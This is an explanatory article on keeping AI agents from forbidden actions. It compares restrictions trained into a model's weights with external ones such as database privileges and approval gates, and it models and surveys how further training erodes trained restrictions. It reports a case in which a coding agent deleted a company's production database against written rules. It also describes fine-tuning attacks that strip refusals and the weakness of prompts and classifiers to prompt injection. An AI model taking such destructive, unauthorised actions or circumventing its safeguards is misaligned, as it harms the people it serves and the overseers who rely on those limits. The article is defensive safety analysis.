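# Restrictions trained into AI models and restrictions enforced from outside: which survive further training

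## The two kinds of restriction and the changes they must survive

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, today usually a large language model, chooses actions such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. Developers can keep an agent from taking an action in two ways. They can train the model until it no longer chooses the action, which creates a *learned restriction*, a limit that exists only as a tendency in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Or they can set up the software, credentials or hardware around the model so that the action fails even if the model chooses it, which is an *external restriction*. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make much the same distinction between controls that change a model's weights or internal activity and controls that surround the finished system, and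 add a third layer, control over the training data.

The distinction matters most for models that keep changing. Companies retrain their models, customers adapt them, and anyone who obtains a copy can train it further. *Continued training* means any change to the weights after the developer has put a restriction in place. *Erosion* occurs when continued training makes the model more likely to choose a forbidden action.

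### One rule, built in two ways

Suppose a software company uses an agent to resolve support tickets. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the customer in the live production database, fixes the problem and closes the ticket. It must never delete production records without a person's approval. Every week the developer retrains the model on new tickets in a test copy of the system, and the training score depends only on whether the agent closed each ticket. On some tickets, the rule and the score conflict. If a duplicate account blocks a customer's login, deleting the duplicate closes the ticket at once, while asking for approval leaves it open until someone answers.

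To make the rule a learned restriction, the developer writes example tickets in which deletion would help, each with the response the company wants, where the agent names the records, explains the problem, asks whether to delete them, and waits for an answer. Training on these examples makes the model more likely to ask and less likely to delete. The agent's database login still allows it to delete records, so if the model issues the command, the database will carry it out.

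The external version starts from that login. The manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, lists DELETE, TRUNCATE (which empties a whole table) and UPDATE as separate privileges, and an administrator can grant some to a login and withhold others. An agent whose login can read and insert records but not delete them gets an error message if it tries to delete one. A table's owner also has the right to destroy it. Nobody can revoke that right separately, and members of the owning role can inherit it, so the agent's login must neither own the tables nor belong to a role that does. Administrators should also be careful about granting UPDATE, because an agent that can overwrite every field of a record can destroy it without deleting anything.

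A login without the right to delete blocks all deletions, even approved ones, so allowing deletions with approval requires another component. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime (the software that carries out an agent's tool calls) with a function that takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the permission rules, and returns "allow", "prompt" (ask a person) or "deny". For the ticket agent, it would return "allow" for a lookup and "prompt" for a deletion. Once a person has approved the deletion, a separate service with its own credential can run it, so the model never holds the right to delete. Agentao applies some hard safety checks before the ordinary rules, so a broad "allow" rule can't override them.

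Such a gate is external only if the agent cannot access the gate's settings. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that an agent that can run commands can also change its own rules. It proposes testing this by trying to access the settings once with a person's credential and once with the agent's, and checking that only the person's attempt succeeds. The gate must also ignore anything the model writes about its own permissions, such as a note that somebody has already approved the call. Designers must also choose how long an approval lasts. In the review *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), only three of the systems involve the user in the decision. Two of them store each answer and apply it to later requests, and one asks every time. For deleting customer records, asking every time is closer to the rule's purpose.

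The *proposed action* is what the model chose, and the *executed action* is what happened after any external restriction acted. If the only restriction is learned, the two are always the same. The agent with the restricted login could propose a deletion every day and never execute one.

A real incident resembles this example. Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, reported that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to its cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds. Both Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own files contained written rules against destructive commands, and Crane said both had failed, according to HotHardware's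 *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the access token was meant for a limited function but carried broad rights, and that the provider required no confirmation.

The press reports rely on Crane's account and on an explanation the model generated afterwards, and such an explanation is weak evidence of why the model acted. The reports also differ on what prompted it to act. Techzine reports that the agent was trying to fix a credentials problem on its own initiative, while Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) adds that it misread a command to clean up unused resources. Under either account, a token without delete permission would have stopped the call.

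### How training changes a model

A language model's weights determine how probable each continuation of a text is. When the continuations include commands, the weights determine how probable each action is. Researchers call a model seen this way a *policy*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For example, the ticket agent might respond to the duplicate account by asking for approval with probability 0.98, deleting the account with probability 0.001, and doing something else the rest of the time (the numbers are invented). The learned restriction is the low probability of deletion in every situation where deletion is possible.

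Training is a series of *gradient updates*. In each one, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes which way each weight should move to improve the score, and shifts the weights slightly that way. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in this process. The weights that make the agent good at closing tickets are largely the same ones that make it ask first, so an update meant to improve its ticket closing can also disturb its habit of asking.

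The common methods differ in where the score comes from:

- In *supervised fine-tuning* the model learns to imitate example responses. The tickets with the model answer "ask, then wait" are of this kind.
- In *preference training* the data are pairs of responses with a mark on the better one. The older route trains a second model to predict the marks and then uses its predictions as reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and adjusts the policy from the pairs, so that the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.
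- In *reinforcement learning* the model makes its own attempts and a reward tells the training program which to reinforce. The reward can come from an automatic check such as a unit test (a small program that tests whether code works). *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes such rewards as binary or sparse: the attempt passes or it does not.

The ticket agent's weekly run uses reinforcement learning on *task reward*, a score for completing the task. This score does not depend on whether the agent asked before deleting unless someone adds that to it. Developers often add a different term, the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the one the run started from. Lambert explains that the larger the penalty's coefficient, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it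 can change to increase reward.

Lambert also gives a formula that shows where each kind of restriction acts. The probability of a whole sequence of events is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step, by two factors:

π(action | state) × p(next state | state, action)

The factor π is the policy, and p is the environment's response, which training does not set. In his thermostat example, the policy determines when the heater switches on, and the physics of the room determines how fast it warms. A learned restriction gives deletion a low probability under π. The restricted login changes p but not π, so an attempted deletion results in an error message and an intact database. Gradient updates change only π, but they can still affect the outcome indirectly if the policy comes to choose other actions that lead to the same data loss.

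*Online learning* means updating a deployed system's weights from its own use. The company that makes Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. The company deploys a checkpoint, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with it, turns the users' responses into reward and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results are good. One cycle takes about five hours. When the company described an earlier system, which suggests a programmer's next edit, it called this practice unusual because most providers trained on fixed datasets and released a new model every few months. The ticket agent would move to online learning if the company running it replaced the weekly training run on test tickets with training on reward from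 live ones.

### Cases that fall between

A system prompt is text that an operator places before every conversation, for instance "never delete production records without approval". Retraining does not alter this text because it is outside the weights, but any update to the weights can change how strongly the model is inclined to follow it. Siddiqui and colleagues add that prompts offer no deterministic assurance and that attackers can get around them by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the model reads. The wording of a rule can also leave gaps. The PocketOS rule, as Business Today reproduces it from the model's explanation, forbade destructive "git commands", git being a tool for managing versions of code. The deletion went through the cloud provider's interface instead, so whether the rule applied was a matter of interpretation, which depended on the model's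 weights. Under continued training, a rule in a system prompt is therefore best treated as a learned restriction.

Many companies also run a classifier, a separate model that reads each command the agent proposes and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The agent's weekly training doesn't change the classifier's weights. But the classifier is also a trained model, with an error rate, and its maker may retrain it. *Position* calls this kind of defence probabilistic for that reason, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* notes that models acting as enforcers give varying answers and are vulnerable to prompt injection. Denying the agent a database privilege has no such error rate, though an administrator can still grant the privilege by mistake.

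Developers can also try to remove knowledge instead of forbidding an action. They can filter the training data or use "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase what the model has learned. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppression, where the model keeps a capability but doesn't show it, from removal, where no method can bring the capability out. Training a model to refuse or to ask first is suppression. Whether filtering and unlearning achieve removal has to be tested by experiment, and the answer matters most when a model's weights are stolen or published.

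### What a limit on action leaves intact

An agent that may not delete records can still predict what deletion would do. The predicting part is called a *world model*, a term *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses for learned models that forecast the consequences of actions. Such forecasts are useful to a restricted agent. The ticket agent can tell the approver that removing the duplicate account would also remove two unpaid invoices. It can also find a harmless substitute, such as marking the account inactive, and recognise that a script called "cleanup" deletes customers. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), which tested planners in synthetic environments, concludes that how well an agent rejects unsafe actions by simulating them depends on how well it understands their indirect consequences.

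The restricted login cannot directly damage this knowledge, because it does not change the weights. This leaves aside what the agent later learns from the login's refusals. It is less obvious that a learned restriction leaves the knowledge intact, because the same weights hold both the forecast and the habit.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. In three open chat models of seven to eight billion weights, the study found one direction in the models' internal activity that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse it. To check that the difference was real, the researchers took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which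 the correct answer is no. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "yes", while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to leave a "no", which is also the form a refusal takes. The experiment covered only small models and chat requests, and it is only indirect support for the claim that an agent trained not to delete retains knowledge of what deletion does.

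Removing the knowledge would take these benefits away. An agent that doesn't know what deletion does cannot warn anyone about it, and may not notice when a command deletes something. According to the explanation quoted by Business Today, the PocketOS agent had guessed that the call would affect only a test environment. If so, the failure was partly a wrong prediction, which less knowledge would not have prevented. The drawback of keeping the knowledge is that anyone who manages to lift the restriction can use the capability.

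### The four changes

Four kinds of change can affect a restricted model after release. They differ in who makes them and what that party can access.

| Change | Who can alter the learned restriction | Who can alter the external restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own training | The developer, on purpose or as a side effect | The developer's administrators |
| Online learning | The developer, through the reward it defines; users, through the behaviour that feeds the reward | The developer's administrators |
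| Fine-tuning by others | The customer, or anyone at all if the weights are public | Whoever runs the model: the provider on its own servers, the customer on theirs |
| Theft of the weights | The thief | The thief, around the stolen copy; the owner, around its own systems |

The developer's weekly training run cannot change the database privilege, because that privilege is stored in the database's own records. The run's effect on the model's habit of asking for approval is harder to predict, but the developer can respond by testing each checkpoint before release, going back to an earlier one, or mixing the approval examples into the new training data.

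Online learning leaves less time for such checks, and it involves people who can change a rule without intending to. If a customer is pleased that a ticket was closed within a minute, their feedback adds to the reward for whatever action closed it, even if that action was a deletion.

Outsiders can fine-tune a developer's model in two ways. A customer can send examples to the provider, which trains and runs the adapted model on its own machines and can keep its filters around it. Or the developer can publish the weights for others to train and use as they wish. Cursor made Composer 2.5 the second way, taking the open weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, training them further on a large body of code and then applying reinforcement learning, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Published weights include the model's learned restrictions, which further training can strengthen or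 weaken, but not the filters on the original developer's servers.

A thief who steals a model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads public weights, except that the developer never agreed to it and may not know. The thief can fine-tune the copy or alter its internal activity while it runs. Both are *tampering*, a change to a model's weights or activations that weakens its safeguards. *Tamper resistance* is how much tampering a learned restriction withstands before it fails. The company's database is still protected, because the stolen weights do not contain a login and the database's privileges apply to the copy as they would to any other intruder. But the thief can connect the copy to other systems, where the only company restrictions still in force are those that remain in the weights.

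## Estimating how task reward raises the chance of a forbidden action

The ticket agent's task reward favours deletion, the forbidden action, when deletion is the quickest way to close a ticket. A model with one situation and two actions, small enough to solve by hand, shows how quickly such a reward can weaken the restriction and what slows this down. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real agent.

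### One situation, two actions

In the duplicate account example, the agent either deletes the account, with probability p, or asks for approval, with probability 1 − p. Let D, the reward advantage of deletion, be the average task reward for deleting minus the average for asking. If a closed ticket scores 1 and an open one scores 0, and nobody answers the request before the attempt ends, D is 1.

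A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which never gives an option a probability of exactly zero. With two options, only the difference between their scores matters. This difference equals the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the first option. A deletion probability of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to z = −6.9, and 1 in a million to z = −13.8. Suppose training adjusts z directly.

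1. The expected reward is the reward for asking plus pD, so it depends on z only through p.
2. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The slope of the expected reward is therefore D p(1 − p).
3. A gradient update moves z by the learning rate h times this slope, so dz/dt = hD p(1 − p), where t counts updates.
4. Converting the change in z back into a change in p brings in p(1 − p) again:

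dp/dt = hD p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, the restriction erodes at a rate proportional to p squared. One factor of p arises because the policy rarely deletes, so deletions contribute little to the average training update. The other arises because a given shift in log-odds changes a small probability only slightly.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation of the same form for the probability that a model writes a wrong answer. In its basic case, the grader gives right answers a higher reward, so that probability falls. Here the forbidden action earns the higher task reward, so the sign is reversed and the probability rises. The constant depends on how the model stores its scores. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives each action its own adjustable score. With two actions, its update doubles the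 speed but doesn't change how the speed depends on p.

Solving the equation gives the number of updates before the agent's probability of deleting reaches 50%. For a small starting probability p0, this is about 1/(hD p0). With h = 0.1 and D = 1, it takes about 10,100 updates from a start of 1 in 1,000 and 10 million from a start of 1 in a million. In the first case, the probability stays below 1% for about 9,000 updates, then climbs to 50% in the remaining 1,100.

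A third action can delay the point at which the forbidden action becomes likely. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy comes close to the best action within 100 updates. If they are 1%, 5% and 94%, it drifts to the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it. For the ticket agent, the second-best action could be marking the account inactive, which is permitted and closes the ticket almost as well. Once the agent usually does that, deletion earns only 0.1 more than its usual action.

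But developers can't rely on this longer delay. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that with K actions and a starting probability x for the best one, standard training can stay stuck for a number of updates proportional to at least 1/x^(K−1), which is 1/x for two actions and 1/x² for three. If the training program reuses each batch of attempts for many updates before collecting a new one, the number of updates falls to at most about (1/x) ln(1/x), however many actions there are. With three actions and a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, that cuts a million updates to about 7,000, leaving out constant factors. Many training systems for language models reuse batches, usually because it is simpler to run.

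### Update rules without the slow start

The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, rather than by how much the parameters change as the plain gradient does. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for a softmax policy, a natural gradient step multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage and then rescales. The paper covers policies with many situations, but in the two-action model its result reduces to dz/dt = hD, so the log-odds rise by the same amount at every update, however rare the action is.

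Under the natural gradient, the wait grows only with ln(1/p0). With the same h and D, it is 69 updates if the forbidden action starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 138 if it starts at 1 in a million. Under the plain gradient, the same drop in starting probability makes the wait a thousand times longer.

Supervised fine-tuning has a similar effect if its examples contain the forbidden action. Suppose the company trains the agent on old tickets in which staff deleted duplicates themselves. The agent can learn from those deletions without first having to delete anything itself. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compares the two kinds of learning in a small model and finds that the gradient contains an extra factor of p only when the learner generates its own data. In the ticket model, training only on deletions raises the probability of deletion to one half in 79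 updates if it starts at 1 in 1,000, and in 148 if it starts at 1 in a million.

### Drawing a rare action

The formulas so far use an exact average over all the actions the policy might take. A real run estimates that average from a finite number of attempts, and reward can reinforce deletion only if a deletion occurs in one of them. With N decision points per update, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For N = 10,000, this is 63% when p is 1 in 10,000 and 0.01% when p is 1 in 100 million. At the lower probability, a weekly run of 1,000 updates would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing at least one deletion.

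Sampling does not change the average direction of training. Updates with a deletion are rare, but each one moves the policy more than the average update does. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends earlier proofs that this sampled form of training still ends at the highest-reward action. A run without deletions is therefore weak evidence that the reward is harmless, because the agent may not have tried the action yet.

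When a deletion does occur, its effect on training depends on the algorithm. A common one for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares the attempts. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, gives the formula for an attempt's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces that attempt. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

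Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, one deletes the account and scores 1, while the other 15 ask first and score 0. The average is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so the deletion's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each of the others gets −0.26. This matches the formula √((1 − p)/p), which Mroueh (2025) derives in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* for the advantage of a success that occurs with frequency p. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result also depends on the group size and on the convention for the standard deviation. Using the sample standard deviation gives 3.75 instead of 3.9, while one deletion in a group of 64 gives 7.9 under the original convention.

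Without the division, the lone deletion would get only 0.94. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that leaves the division out because dividing gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts score the same. But since the formula treats a rare correct answer the same as a rare violation that earns reward, a model trained with this variant also learns less from a rare correct answer to a hard problem, which is often what the developer wants it to pick up.

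The division also cancels out the size of the difference in reward. If deletion scored 1.01 and asking scored 1.00, the lone deletion would still get an advantage of about 3.9. A tiny gain in task reward can therefore push the model toward deletion as strongly as a large one.

Rad and colleagues derive the dynamics for very large groups, where the speed with a perfect grader is proportional to p^1.5 instead of p². This makes erosion from a tiny probability look faster than it would be with 16 attempts. A lone success in 16 attempts has an advantage of at most 3.9, while their formula implies an advantage of 1,000 at a probability of 1 in a million. The table compares the rules.

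| Update rule (h = 0.1, D = 1) | Updates to reach 50% from 1 in 1,000 | Updates to reach 50% from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 10,100 | 10 million |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | about 2,700 | about 2.6 million |
| GRPO, very large groups | 630 | 20,000 |
| Supervised training on deletions | 79 | 148 |
| Natural gradient | 69 | 138 |

The learning rate means slightly different things in different rows, so the useful comparison is between the two columns. Lowering the initial probability of deletion greatly delays its rise for an agent trained with plain policy gradients or GRPO with small groups, but only slightly in the last two rows.

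### What a KL penalty changes

Let b be the strength of the KL penalty, the charge for moving away from a reference policy, and let the reference be the restricted agent, which deletes with probability p0. The score becomes the expected reward minus b times the KL divergence, which for two actions is

p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0))

Training stops where the slope of the score is zero. At that point the log-odds of deletion have risen by exactly D/b, so the odds are the original odds multiplied by exp(D/b). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the general form for language models, in which the best policy is the reference policy times exp(reward/b), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). The result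 holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

The exponential makes the outcome very sensitive to b. If the agent starts with a 1 in a million chance of deleting and D = 1, a penalty of b = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the agent deletes 2.2% of the time. At b = 0.05, the factor is 485 million and the agent deletes 99.8% of the time.

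The penalty cannot rule out deletion because it can subtract only a finite amount. An agent that deleted every time would incur a penalty of b × ln(1/p0), which is 13.8b when p0 is 1 in a million. At b = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the reward of 1 for deleting. At b = 0.05 it is 0.69, so deleting every time yields a net gain. The penalty would be infinite only if the reference probability were exactly zero, and softmax never produces a zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those with nonzero reference probability.

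The penalty has no effect at the start of the run, when the policy and the reference are identical, and it grows stronger as they diverge. With b = 0.1, it cancels only 23% of the original pressure by the time the odds of deletion have risen tenfold.

A stronger penalty would preserve the restriction better, but it would also limit improvements the developer wants, because it applies to wanted and unwanted changes alike. Keeping deletion at or below 1 in 100,000 requires b of at least 0.43. Suppose the agent also has a useful habit, such as checking for a second account before replying, which it starts out showing 1% of the time and which also earns an extra reward of 1. With b = 0.43, training would raise that habit to only about 9%, compared with more than 99% with b = 0.1.

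The choice of reference matters as much as the strength of the penalty. If each weekly run uses its own starting checkpoint as the reference, the permitted increases multiply. With b = 1, a single run raises the odds of deletion by a factor of 2.7. If every run trains until it reaches its optimum, an agent whose probability of deletion started at 1 in a million would pass one half in the fourteenth week. A reference fixed at the original restricted checkpoint would keep the total increase to a factor of 2.7. Rad and colleagues show the limiting case, where the penalty measures distance from the policy at the previous step and the odds grow as steadily as under the natural gradient.

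Normalising the rewards weakens the penalty further. In Mroueh's analysis of GRPO with a KL penalty, the difference between the two normalised rewards replaces D in the exponent. When success scores 1 and failure 0, that difference is never much below 2. A penalty of b = 0.1, which held deletion to 2.2% with plain rewards, would then let it reach at least 99.8%. The calculation assumes an exact success rate and the best possible policy in each round, so the figure is a limit, not a forecast. Still, normalising the rewards may make a previously safe value of b unsafe.

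### Fining violations

A developer can also reduce D, the reward advantage of deletion, by penalising unauthorised deletions. Suppose a grader checks each attempt, detects an unauthorised deletion with probability q, and subtracts a penalty c from the reward when it does. Deletion's average advantage becomes D − qc. Training stops favouring deletion when qc equals D, and makes deletion less likely when qc is larger. To cancel the advantage, the penalty must therefore be five times D if the grader detects one violation in five, and a hundred times D if it detects one in a hundred. A smaller penalty slows the erosion of the restriction but doesn't stop it. With D = 1, q = 0.2 and c = 2, for example, the remaining advantage is 0.6 and erosion takes about 1.7 times as long.

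False alarms raise the break-even fine. If the grader also fines a share f of the attempts in which the agent properly asked, the fine lowers deletion's advantage by only (q − f)c. With 20% detection and 10% false alarms, the break-even fine doubles to ten times the gain. If the two rates are equal, no fine affects the choice between deleting and asking.

This rule can fail for rare violations because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts ask first and score the same. If the sixteenth deletes and escapes detection, its advantage is +3.9. If the grader detects it and the penalty exceeds the gain, its advantage is −3.9, however large the penalty. If the grader detects one violation in five, the average advantage of deleting is 0.8 × 3.9 − 0.2 × 3.9, or about +2.3, so training still favours deletion. To discourage deletion in this case, the grader must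 detect more than half of the violations. The size of the penalty matters again when the other attempts differ in score, or when the developer uses the variant without the division.

Rad and colleagues tested how much such error rates determine whether training makes a model better or worse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open three-billion-weight model, to write Python programs, and deliberately corrupted the test results that served as reward. The model initially solved about 13% of the validation problems. With clean rewards, it reached 20.8% after 1,410 updates. When correct and incorrect programs had the same chance of passing, it ended at 13.4%. When correct programs passed 50% of the time and incorrect ones 60%, it fell to 0.16%.

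A ten-point advantage for the wrong behaviour was enough to destroy the skill almost completely. The researchers warn that overlong answers, which automatically scored zero, may have contributed to the collapse. The model already gave wrong answers 87% of the time at the start, so the experiment supports the theory's prediction about the direction of change but does not test how long a one-in-a-million action takes to spread.

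### When there is no direct pressure

Task reward does not directly push the model toward deletion when D is zero or negative. D is zero if asking earns as much reward as deleting, for instance when a simulated approver in the test copy answers immediately and the ticket still closes. D is negative if the fine exceeds the gain, or if attempts to delete fail and waste time.

When D = 0, the probability of the forbidden action can still change at random because each batch contains a random selection of attempts. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift and find that the changes shrink as the probability approaches zero. A rare deletion would not become common this way within any ordinary training run.

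With a negative D, the probability falls slowly because the same factor of p² applies: an agent that rarely deletes is rarely penalized. Under the plain gradient, pushing the probability of deletion from one half down to 1 in a million takes exactly as many updates as the climb back would take under an equal and opposite reward. Making a restriction strong through penalties alone therefore takes many updates. Training on example responses in which the agent asks first lowers the log-odds in proportion to the remaining probability of deletion, so its effect also fades as the restriction improves.

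### The indirect route through shared weights

The two-action model omits several features of real training. A real deletion is a long sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. D varies from ticket to ticket and changes as the agent finds other ways to close them. Practical optimisers rescale the step for each weight, so training follows neither the plain gradient nor the natural gradient exactly. Most importantly, training adjusts billions of weights shared across all tasks, while the two-action model has a single parameter that affects only the choice between its two actions.

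Erosion through the reward for the forbidden action is the *direct route*. In the *indirect route*, updates for other tasks move weights that also affect the forbidden action. Suppose the agent also trains on a task in which deletion is allowed, clearing temporary files, and that part of its tendency to delete is common to both situations. Let u be the probability that it deletes the temporary files and E the reward advantage of doing so. As the agent learns this task, the shared parameter rises at the rate hE u(1 − u), and the probability of deleting customer records rises with it:

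dp/dt = hE u(1 − u) p(1 − p)

This expression contains p once, while the one for the direct route contains it twice. The equation adapts one from *Ray Interference* (Schaul et al.), in which two tasks share a parameter in this way. If E equals D and the agent clears the temporary files half the time, the indirect push is 250 times as strong as the direct one when p is 1 in 1,000, and 250,000 times as strong when p is 1 in a million. This can happen even if the agent never deletes a customer record during training.

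The indirect push ends when the agent has learned the other task, because u(1 − u) then approaches zero. Suppose the agent goes from clearing temporary files 10% of the time to 99%, and half of this change passes through the shared parameter. The odds of deleting a customer record rise about thirtyfold, from 1 in a million to 3 in 100,000. The restriction still looks strong, but the direct route now has many more deletions to reinforce. The chance that an update with 10,000 decision points contains a forbidden deletion rises from 1% to 26%, and the wait under the plain gradient falls from 10 million updates to about 335,000.

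None of the remedies for the direct route reliably blocks the indirect one. Setting D to zero removes only the reward for the forbidden action. A fine has no effect on an action the agent never takes in training. Even the KL penalty offers limited protection, because the training program computes it only on the policy's responses to the training tasks. If none of those tasks includes a ticket with a duplicate account, the penalty does not measure any change in how the agent would handle one.

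Sharing can also help. In Schaul and colleagues' example, the two tasks reward opposite actions, so progress on one lowers the probability of the rewarded action in the other. A training task that rewards the agent for asking before it changes a customer's address could also strengthen its habit of asking before deletions. The sign and size of the effect depend on how a particular model represents the two tasks and can't be calculated from a formula of this kind, so researchers have to retrain restricted models and measure the effect.

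## What experiments found when restricted models were trained further

Most experiments on this question start with a model trained to refuse harmful requests, train it further on other data, and measure how often it still refuses. Qi, Zeng and colleagues published the best-known early result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). In a deliberate attack, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of about $0.20, which disabled many of its guardrails. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the guardrails, but less.

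Other groups soon saw the same side effect. Lyu and colleagues (2024) found that models became more harmful after fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning and medical knowledge. He and colleagues (2024) studied which harmless examples are most likely to cause the effect, and Li and colleagues (2025) found that training on written-out reasoning can make the effect worse. None of these datasets contains forbidden requests, so researchers had to explain why training on them weakens the restriction.

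### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) proposed one explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. If the response opens with "I cannot", a refusal follows, but if something makes it open with "Sure", safety training has done little to make the model refuse later in the response. If so, training on an unrelated task could undo the restriction just by changing the usual opening.

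Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on demonstrations of harmless tasks. Before this training, every refusal the model gave on their harmful web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals on harmful coding tasks began with "I can't". Afterward, its most probable opening words on harmful web tasks were ones that start carrying out the task.

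They then forced the fine-tuned agent to begin every response with "I can't". On the web tasks, the share of harmful tasks it executed fell from 76.2% to zero, and it refused all of them. The agent could still complete a refusal on these tasks but had stopped starting one. On the coding tasks, the same words reduced harmful executions only from 63.4% to 48.1%, and the agent refused just 11.1% of the time. It sometimes wrote "I can't" and then ran the harmful code anyway, so fine-tuning had changed more than how its responses began. The forced opening also roughly halved the agent's success on harmless tasks, so it made the agent refuse indiscriminately.

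### Refusals as an outlier

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole refusal instead of its first words. Refusals are nearly the same whatever the request, unlike ordinary answers. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to a sample of 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common five-word opening for harmless requests appeared in about 1% of responses. The researchers call such a refusal an *outlier mode*, meaning a narrow, stereotyped response that is improbable under the original model and hardly depends on the prompt. They argue that a model both learns and loses such a response quickly.

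To check the first half of this claim, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, and separately with a fixed sentence unrelated to safety. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. They also measured the size of the gradient that each kind of target produced at the model's output layer. It was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string and only 7.3 for a safe response written for the specific request. By this measure, learning a stock refusal looks much like memorising an arbitrary phrase.

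For the second half, the researchers trained three base models of seven to eight billion weights, each on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful ones came with one of three kinds of answer: a stock refusal, the usual answer of an instruction-tuned model, or a "natural" response that discussed why the request was harmful. They then trained every model on 10,000 more harmless instructions. Before and after this step, a language model judged whether the answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, were safe. The final column below gives the share of safe answers after the step divided by the share before it.

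| Model | Answers used in safety training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| | Usual answers | 46.5% | 63.8% | 68% |
| | Natural responses | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| | Usual answers | 18.3% | 73.2% | 33% |
| | Natural responses | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
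| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
| | Usual answers | 37.7% | 68.7% | 50% |
| | Natural responses | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

Models trained on natural responses ended up safest in all three cases, and stock refusals held up worst. But part of the advantage of natural responses predated the further training. On Qwen, the usual answers survived better than the natural ones, and on Mistral the two survived equally well. After the further training, even the safest model gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

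In a second test, the models were trained further on GSM8K, a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems. After three passes through the set, the Llama model with stock refusals refused 16.2% of the AdvBench requests, down from 60.6%. The one with natural responses refused 34.2%, down from 67.7%. Arithmetic problems don't directly train a model to help with harmful requests, so this is a clear case of the indirect route through shared weights.

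The amount of further training matters too. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of harmless training instructions from 1,000 to 10,000 and found that harmfulness rose slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelled off. One would expect it to level off if the disturbance ends once the model has learned the new task, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

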